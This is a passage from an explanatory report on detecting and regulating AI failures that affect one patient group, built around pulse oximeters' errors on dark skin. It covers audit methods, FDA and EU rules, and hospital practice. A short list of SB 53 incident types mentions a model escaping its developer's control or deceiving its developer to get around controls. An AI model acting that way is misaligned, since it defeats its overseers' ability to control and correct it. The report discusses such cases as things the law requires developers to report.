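| No clustering, all errors together | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The highest score, 0.91, came from a technical record that included the view, so the search worked best when the failing group already had a field in the record. With wrong labels, clustering the images did no better than looking at all the errors together. The conditions were also favourable, because the failing group made up 20% of the test images. Performance in the wrong-labels test improved when Liu and colleagues raised that share to 30%, which suggests that a group making up 2% of patients would be much harder to find.

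In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) searched real chest X-rays, in which no failure had been planted, and found clusters where a model was less than 60% accurate, compared with about 90% in most others. Splitting the same images by recorded characteristics, such as sex and age, showed no group with accuracy that low. The clusters did not match patients' sex, age or ethnicity, so searching for clusters and comparing recorded groups can find different failures.

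Some of these gaps may be less alarming than they look. Bissoto and colleagues found a cluster of 738 skin images on which the model's accuracy was only 5%. Just 17 showed cancer, so the model must have called nearly all the harmless ones malignant. Their method uses the model's predictions to form clusters, so it can group false alarms together. When cancer is rare, a cluster of positive predictions will have low accuracy even if the model doesn't put any type of patient at a disadvantage.

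A cluster can also be real but useless to a doctor. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that the groups clustering discovers may be hard to interpret clinically, and proposes tying them to characteristics that people can understand. Clustering also cannot recover information that the embedding has discarded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) reports that embeddings often suppress the irregularities that cause a model to fail, such as subtle differences in how a machine took the image.

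The same limit would have applied to oximeters. A hospital's paired oximeter and blood readings don't include an image of the patient's skin. An algorithm might have found the failing group by using patients' recorded race, but it would have been unlikely to find it from the readings alone.

Any search through many possible groups will turn up some with bad results by chance. The analyst should therefore define the suspected group in words and test it on new cases. Drawing half of the next audits from that group, as in the earlier example, would do this efficiently.

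### Multicalibration

Multicalibration checks a large collection of overlapping groups at once. A model is calibrated if about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the disease, and likewise for other risk levels. It is multicalibrated if this holds within every group in a specified collection, such as women, people over 70, and women over 70. The usual algorithm looks for a group and a range of scores where predictions are too high or too low, adjusts those predictions, and repeats until it finds no sizeable error.

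The collection of groups still has to include the failing one. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) notes that the method may overlook groups that nobody specified. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) explains that including every combination of characteristics soon becomes impractical. *MCGrad* (2025) reports that, in commercial use, many engineers struggled to say which groups they should protect. Its system does not require them to list the groups by hand, but it can use only the information it receives.

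Multicalibration also does not guarantee that a model misses the same share of cases in every group. When Roy and colleagues recalibrated simulated models separately for each group, the gap in error rates shrank in only 19 of 48 runs. Setting a separate threshold for each group shrank the gap in all 48, but that raises the same objections as race correction.

Nor can the method detect a wrong target, such as the cost of care when it stands in for illness.

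### Missing group data and privacy

If the group has a name but the records do not identify its members, analysts can try a proxy. For race, a common one combines surname and address. Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black, and that Black people are three times as likely as others to live in a certain neighbourhood. For someone with that surname who lives there, the estimated probability of being Black is

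$$\frac{0.4 \times 3}{0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 1} \approx 67\%$$

This assumes that, within each racial group, surname has no bearing on where people live.

Random mistakes in a proxy make a gap between groups look smaller, as happens when recorded race is used but the real cause is skin colour. Other mistakes can exaggerate the gap. Suppose a problem at the local hospital raises a model's error rate to 6% in one neighbourhood, compared with 3% elsewhere, whatever a person's race. Half of the Black patients live in that neighbourhood, and a tenth of the others. The error rate is then 4.5% for Black patients and 3.3% for everyone else, a gap of 1.2 points. An analyst who treated everyone in the neighbourhood as Black, and nobody else, would report a gap of 3 points and wrongly attribute it to race.

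The analyst may get no warning that a proxy is wrong. Roy and colleagues tested a tool meant to identify the cause of a gap by altering the data columns thought to stand in for group membership. It classified all 144 cases correctly when they gave it the right columns. With the wrong columns, it recognised none of the 48 cases in which the model caused the gap, and nothing in its output indicated the error.

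Recording the characteristic directly would avoid these errors, but many people have good reason to object. A file that lists race, disability or immigration status can leak, or a later owner can use it to discriminate. The people most at risk are often those the monitoring is meant to protect. Guessing the characteristic from a surname does not answer the objection, because the organisation then holds sensitive information that people did not agree to give, some of it false.

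Monitoring needs far less data than critics may fear. In the audit example, about 1,500 checked cases were enough, so an organisation could ask a sample of users to take part and leave everyone else's records alone. However, people who agree may differ from those who refuse, and a group that distrusts the organisation may be missing from the sample.

A separate body could also hold the sensitive data and release only totals, much as the insurers in the FDA's Sentinel system keep their own records. Totals for very small groups can still reveal individuals, so the body could add random noise to each published count to prevent anyone from telling whether a particular person is included. For a group with 10 audited cases a month, the expected number of errors is 0.6, and noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 would hide it. Over 745 cases, the expected number is about 45, and the same noise,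 added once to the total, would hardly matter. Publishing less often therefore protects privacy with little loss of accuracy, but outsiders would learn of a failure later.

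## What monitoring do AI rules and developers provide today?

None of the main rules for AI in the United States or the European Union would reliably have exposed the oximeters' error on dark skin. The FDA lets most makers of medical AI decide whether to measure how well their products work after sale. European rules require more monitoring, but lawmakers have postponed the parts written for AI. California and New York require large AI developers to report incidents, but a hard-to-notice error affecting one group would not qualify.

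| Arrangement | Who must monitor | Results by group | Who sees them | What must follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA advice on AI devices (draft) | Manufacturer, usually by choice | Recommended before sale only | FDA, if the manufacturer submits them | Nothing fixed in advance |
| US reports of device faults | Manufacturers and hospitals | No | FDA and the public | An investigation, sometimes a recall |
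| EU device law | Manufacturer | Not required | Inspectors and regulators | Corrective action if the risk is unacceptable |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Provider, with information from users | Where appropriate, in the instructions | Users and regulators | Correction, withdrawal or recall |
| California and New York laws on large models | Developer | No | State officials | A report, but no set remedy |

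### The FDA's rules for AI devices

The FDA set out its approach in draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). According to Taylor, finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The guidance would not be legally binding.

For tests before sale, the FDA recommends separate results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, hospital and equipment, in addition to a pooled figure like ARMS. Skin tone is not on the list, although a manufacturer could include it as another relevant factor. A study needs enough people in a group to measure performance reliably only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that group. Otherwise the FDA recommends "reasonable numbers" of patients. A company that makes no claim about dark skin can therefore run a smaller study than one that claims equal accuracy across skin tones.

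The FDA says manufacturers should have a plan for monitoring performance after sale. But nearly all AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, for which the agency generally does not require companies to submit such a plan. It can require one for some new types of device, and can make one a condition of approval for the riskiest devices.

The FDA's draft suggests that a plan should cover changes in the patients, the incoming data and the way staff use the device. The plan should also describe how the company will correct problems and tell users about them. The draft emphasizes performance that gets worse, but the oximeters' performance never did. The suggested plan also does not include a comparison between groups.

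Manufacturers can also agree on future changes with the FDA in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests each new version must pass, and the likely effects on safety. If a new version stays within the plan and passes the tests, the company can release it without another application. *From Bench to Bedside*, a legal analysis, describes the international principles for these plans as far from settled.

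Such a plan could prevent some subgroup failures. Suppose the maker of a medical dictation system promised not to release any version whose word error rate rose by more than 2 percentage points for any of ten listed accents. Whisper's large-v3 model, whose error rate for Indian accents was almost 6 points higher than the medium model's, would have failed that test. But a new version that was as bad for one group as the old version would pass.

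The FDA is still working out how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use. In September 2025 it asked the public which measures, data sources and warning signs organisations use to evaluate these devices after sale. On 3 December 2026 ECRI (2026), a patient-safety non-profit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help it develop a method. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, gave no timetable, but he mentioned skin colour as a reason why evidence from one population might not apply to another.

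The FDA has separate plans for generative AI, which produces text or images. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper that covered monitoring after sale, and it received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The paper proposes sorting devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. In its response, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports that approach but wants refinements.

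Neither factor measures how easily a user would notice an error. An oximeter would rank low for independence because it only displays a number and a nurse makes the decision. But the nurse offers little protection against a wrong number that looks normal.

### Fault reports and recalls

Makers of AI devices must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA, just as oximeter makers must. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023 on devices with 510(k) clearance. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home blood sugar meter, accounted for 594 of them. The researchers caution that this does not mean either product is unsafe, since its manufacturer may report more diligently.

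About 91% of the reports concerned malfunctions. Only two concerned deaths, and neither accompanying account attributed the death to the device. Every report lacked the location of the event, and 73% omitted whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on devices in general. An investigator would struggle to tell from these records which kinds of patients or hospitals had problems.

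Better forms would not solve this, because many AI errors can be seen only across many cases. The researchers give the example of a model that estimates an 80% chance of disease. If the patient is healthy, the model may still be right, since one in five patients with that estimate should be healthy. But if the model gives 100 people an 80% chance and only 30 are ill, its estimates are too high.

Even the total can look right when one group's results are wrong. Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 people an 80% chance of disease, and 800 are ill, as predicted. If 900 of them belong to one group and 738 of those are ill, the rate is 82% in that group but only 62% in the other. The overall rate does not show this difference, and no individual case would justify a report.

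*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices had 182 recalls in total, including 109 for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all 510(k) devices.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of being recalled, after adjustment. A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), is less conclusive. It followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. Devices missing information on clinical studies were recalled at a 39% higher rate, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to three and a half times as high.

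These recall rates are weak evidence about subgroup failures. Lee and colleagues sorted recalls by causes such as measurement errors, loss of function and physical hazards, so a device that failed one group would not stand out. A company also has to learn of a fault before it can recall a device, so a device that fails one group unnoticed may never be recalled and would count as a success in both studies.

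*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that public documents gave no demographic details of the study population for 95.5% of devices and no assessment of bias for 91.3%. Companies may have given the FDA more than they published, as oximeter makers did, but a hospital choosing between two products could not see the unpublished information.

### Europe's duties

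The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021 and covers AI that qualifies as a medical device. It requires manufacturers to actively collect and analyse data on their products instead of waiting for complaints. For all but the lowest-risk devices, they must also write regular safety reports that include estimates of the number and characteristics of the people using the device. These estimates would supply some of the denominator missing from American fault reports.

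Manufacturers must report a serious incident within 15 days, or 10 if someone died. Under Article 88 of the regulation, they must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents. Reporting such increases improves on counting injuries one at a time, but it would have missed the oximeters' error, which was not increasing. The regulation would have exposed the error only if the manufacturer had chosen to compare readings with blood samples separately by skin tone, which no article specifically requires.

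The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to collect data on the system's performance throughout its life and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements include examining training and test data for bias. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups. A provider that finds that its system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

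Together, these articles come closest to a rule that would have exposed the oximeter error if it had occurred in an AI system. A provider that had to state its system's accuracy for people with dark skin would first have to measure it. Whether this exposed the error would depend largely on who decided whether such a figure was appropriate and how many people the provider tested.

The Act could also make a subgroup failure reportable in itself. Its definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and those laws prohibit racial discrimination in healthcare. For AI medical devices, this is the only kind of serious incident that providers must report under the Act, because device law already covers injuries. A lawyer could argue that a diagnostic system breaches those rights if it misses far more disease in one ethnic group, but someone would have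 to find the gap first.

None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, gives the postponed dates. Rules for systems with listed sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the European standards bodies twice missed their deadline for the technical standards companies are supposed to follow. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management.

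International guidance will not fill the gap in the meantime. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from a forum of medical device regulators, offers shared concepts that each country may adopt or ignore.

### General-purpose models and health chatbots

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced AI models. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), as the law is formally called, requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Four kinds of event qualify:

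- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing crimes or cyberattacks itself, or escaping control.

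An error like the oximeters' could not qualify, however many people it harmed. Suppose a chatbot reassured 1,000 people with dark skin who had a dangerous rash, and 60 of them died. The deaths would exceed the threshold of 50, but they would come from separate conversations that did not involve building a weapon, and in which the model behaved as its developer intended.

The public would not see the reports in any case, because the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must, however, publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, but these concern catastrophic risks.

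New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's model. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). That deadline is shorter than California's, but it doesn't help expose errors that nobody has to report.

The EU's definition is wider. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. Serious harm to one person's health can count, so a death might trigger a report if the family could show that a chatbot's bad advice led to it. A difference in error rates between two groups is much less likely to trigger one if no victim has been identified.

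Many health chatbots are not legally medical devices. US law treats AI as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). The FDA does not typically regulate general wellness information. OpenAI says it does not intend ChatGPT Health for diagnosis or treatment. If the FDA accepts that description, OpenAI does not have to report the chatbot's errors as a device manufacturer would.

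Many people will use ChatGPT Health to decide whether to see a doctor, much as they used oximeters sold for sport. Outside researchers, not a monitoring system, discovered how often it underestimates emergencies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA's generative AI rules to exclude any software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. That would spare companies from treating a fitness app like an X-ray system, but it would also leave monitoring of health chatbots mostly to their developers.

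### What developers check for themselves

Developers already study how people use their models, but few of these studies measure errors by group. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, did compare groups by testing whether ChatGPT treats users differently according to their names. The researchers took requests based on real use and compared ChatGPT's answers to users with names typical of different genders and ethnic groups. A language model searched the pairs of answers for stereotypes. The researchers found no difference in overall quality and judged that harmful stereotypes explained fewer than 1% of the differences that names produced.

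This is good evidence about names, because the request stayed the same. It would not reveal a failure that depends on what people write or how they write it, such as worse advice for those who play down their symptoms. The automated judge also matched human raters less closely on racial stereotypes than on gender stereotypes.

Anthropic's *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) sorts real conversations into topics without showing staff the individual texts. It can reveal uses that nobody had thought to test, such as a surge of questions about a particular drug. But it has no reference standard for judging the answers, so it could show that 50,000 people had asked about chest pain last month without showing whether the answers were worse for women.

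A developer could combine the two approaches by using a system like Clio to find the common types of health question, asking doctors to check a sample of the answers, and publishing error rates by group for users who agreed to say which groups they belong to. No US law requires developers to do this.

### What hospitals have found

Hospitals can measure errors more easily because they often learn what happened to the patient. About 65% of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023, according to *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025). Of these, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals reported this themselves, and a check could be anything from a single spreadsheet to a permanent programme.

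A careful audit can find a group that a model fails. *Considerations in the Reliability and Fairness Audits of Predictive Models for Advance Care Planning* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) describes how Stanford researchers audited two models that identify patients who might need to discuss end-of-life care. They judged the models against doctors' answers when asked whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a given time. Neither model performed differently for men and women overall, but both missed more of the relevant patients among Hispanic men whose recorded race was "Other". Comparing results by sex and by race separately could have hidden this failure.

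A similar audit that compared oximeter readings with blood samples and had patients' race on record would probably have exposed the oximeters' error in a large hospital. The AI audit took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months. A hospital that spent as long every year on each of 50 AI tools would need about three full-time staff. Large teaching hospitals could afford that, but many small hospitals could not, and their patients may differ from those at large ones.

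Some hospitals switch off AI tools that perform poorly. The University of Michigan's hospital deactivated a sepsis alarm in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the model was raising spurious alerts (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*). Staff are less likely to notice when an alarm misses too many cases in one group of patients.

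Monitoring can produce too many alarms. If nothing is wrong, a hospital that tests each of 50 tools in ten groups every month at the 5% level can expect 25 false alarms a month, and staff would soon stop investigating them.

It is also not always clear who should respond. Schabacker told hospital buyers to decide in advance who has the authority to act. Health Data Management distinguishes between overriding one result, suspending a tool across a ward, and deciding that it is safe to use again. Requiring a doctor to review each result is not enough, because a hospital may not know how often reviewers catch serious errors. ECRI has opened its own problem-reporting network to AI so that staff can report problems there, but like the FDA's system, it depends on somebody noticing them.

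Some researchers recommend less monitoring because of the burden it creates. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025) argues that hospitals will not adopt monitoring that burdens staff too much, and would concentrate it on devices with unpredictable outputs that could seriously harm patients. Under the proposal, published by the Paragon Health Institute, companies would periodically rerun their existing test data to check that results were stable, and health systems would pool their records to spot harmful trends.

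The concern about cost is justified, but this way of choosing devices would have missed the oximeter, because its output and its error were both predictable. Rerunning the original test data would have confirmed only that it still worked well on the same dozen volunteers. Pooled records could have exposed the problem if somebody had analysed them by race or skin tone.

### Proposals for a duty to act

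The oximeter's history shows that finding a failure is not enough, and several proposals would attach consequences to the evidence. A study of 943 fault reports suggests that manufacturers send regulators an update every three months that includes performance in different demographic and socioeconomic groups. The FDA would recommend the performance measures after consulting industry. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data, whereas at present a device stays on sale until somebody shows that it is harmful.

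A duty to act needs a threshold, and the burden of proof matters. Suppose a regulator decides that the share of sick patients a tool misses may be at most 5 percentage points higher in one group than in the others. In the other groups, the tool misses 10% of 1,000 sick patients. The regulator could require action only if the data prove that the gap exceeds 5 points, or require action unless the data prove that the gap is smaller.

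| Sick patients checked in the group | Missed | Measured gap | 95% range for the gap | Act if proven above 5 | Act unless proven below 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 10 points | 1.9 to 18.1 | No | Yes |
| 400 | 20% | 10 points | 5.7 to 14.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | 10% | 0 points | −6.2 to 6.2 | No | Yes |
| 400 | 10% | 0 points | −3.5 to 3.5 | No | No |

Under the first rule, a company benefits from checking few people, because a small sample can rarely prove anything. The second rule removes that incentive but would penalise a fair tool if the group is small. A regulator could reduce the harm by matching its response to the evidence. The company would have to correct any large gap that the data prove. If the data are insufficient, it would have to collect more and tell users that performance in the group is uncertain. The FDA's draft guidance for oximeters already places the burden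 of proof on the manufacturer.

A limit on the gap between groups should come with a minimum standard for everyone. Otherwise a company could comply by making the tool worse for the group it serves best. For example, an oximeter that read too high by the same amount on all skin tones would meet the limit.

Without a deadline, a company can study a known problem indefinitely. Firm deadlines can work, as the US transplant network showed when it gave hospitals a year to correct kidney patients' waiting times. For AI, a regulator might allow a month to warn users and six months to correct the error. The right periods would depend on how dangerous the error is, and a rushed update can create a failure in another group.

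Publishing results by group would put pressure on companies even without a regulator. Schabacker wants suppliers to disclose whose data they used, in something like a nutrition label. A label that also gave error rates and sample sizes for each group would let a hospital with many Black patients choose the product that works best for those patients. Companies might respond by testing only the groups for which they expect good results, so somebody else would have to choose which groups to test.

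Withdrawing an AI tool is the strongest sanction, and it can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Suppose doctors working alone find 50% of cancers in each of two groups, and with an AI tool they find 80% in the first group and 60% in the second. Withdrawing the tool would end the unfairness, but doctors would miss 10 more of every 100 cancers in the second group. A warning, a second test or a different threshold would serve those patients better while the company fixes the model. Withdrawal makes more sense when a tool does worse for a group than ordinary care, or when a safer alternative is available.
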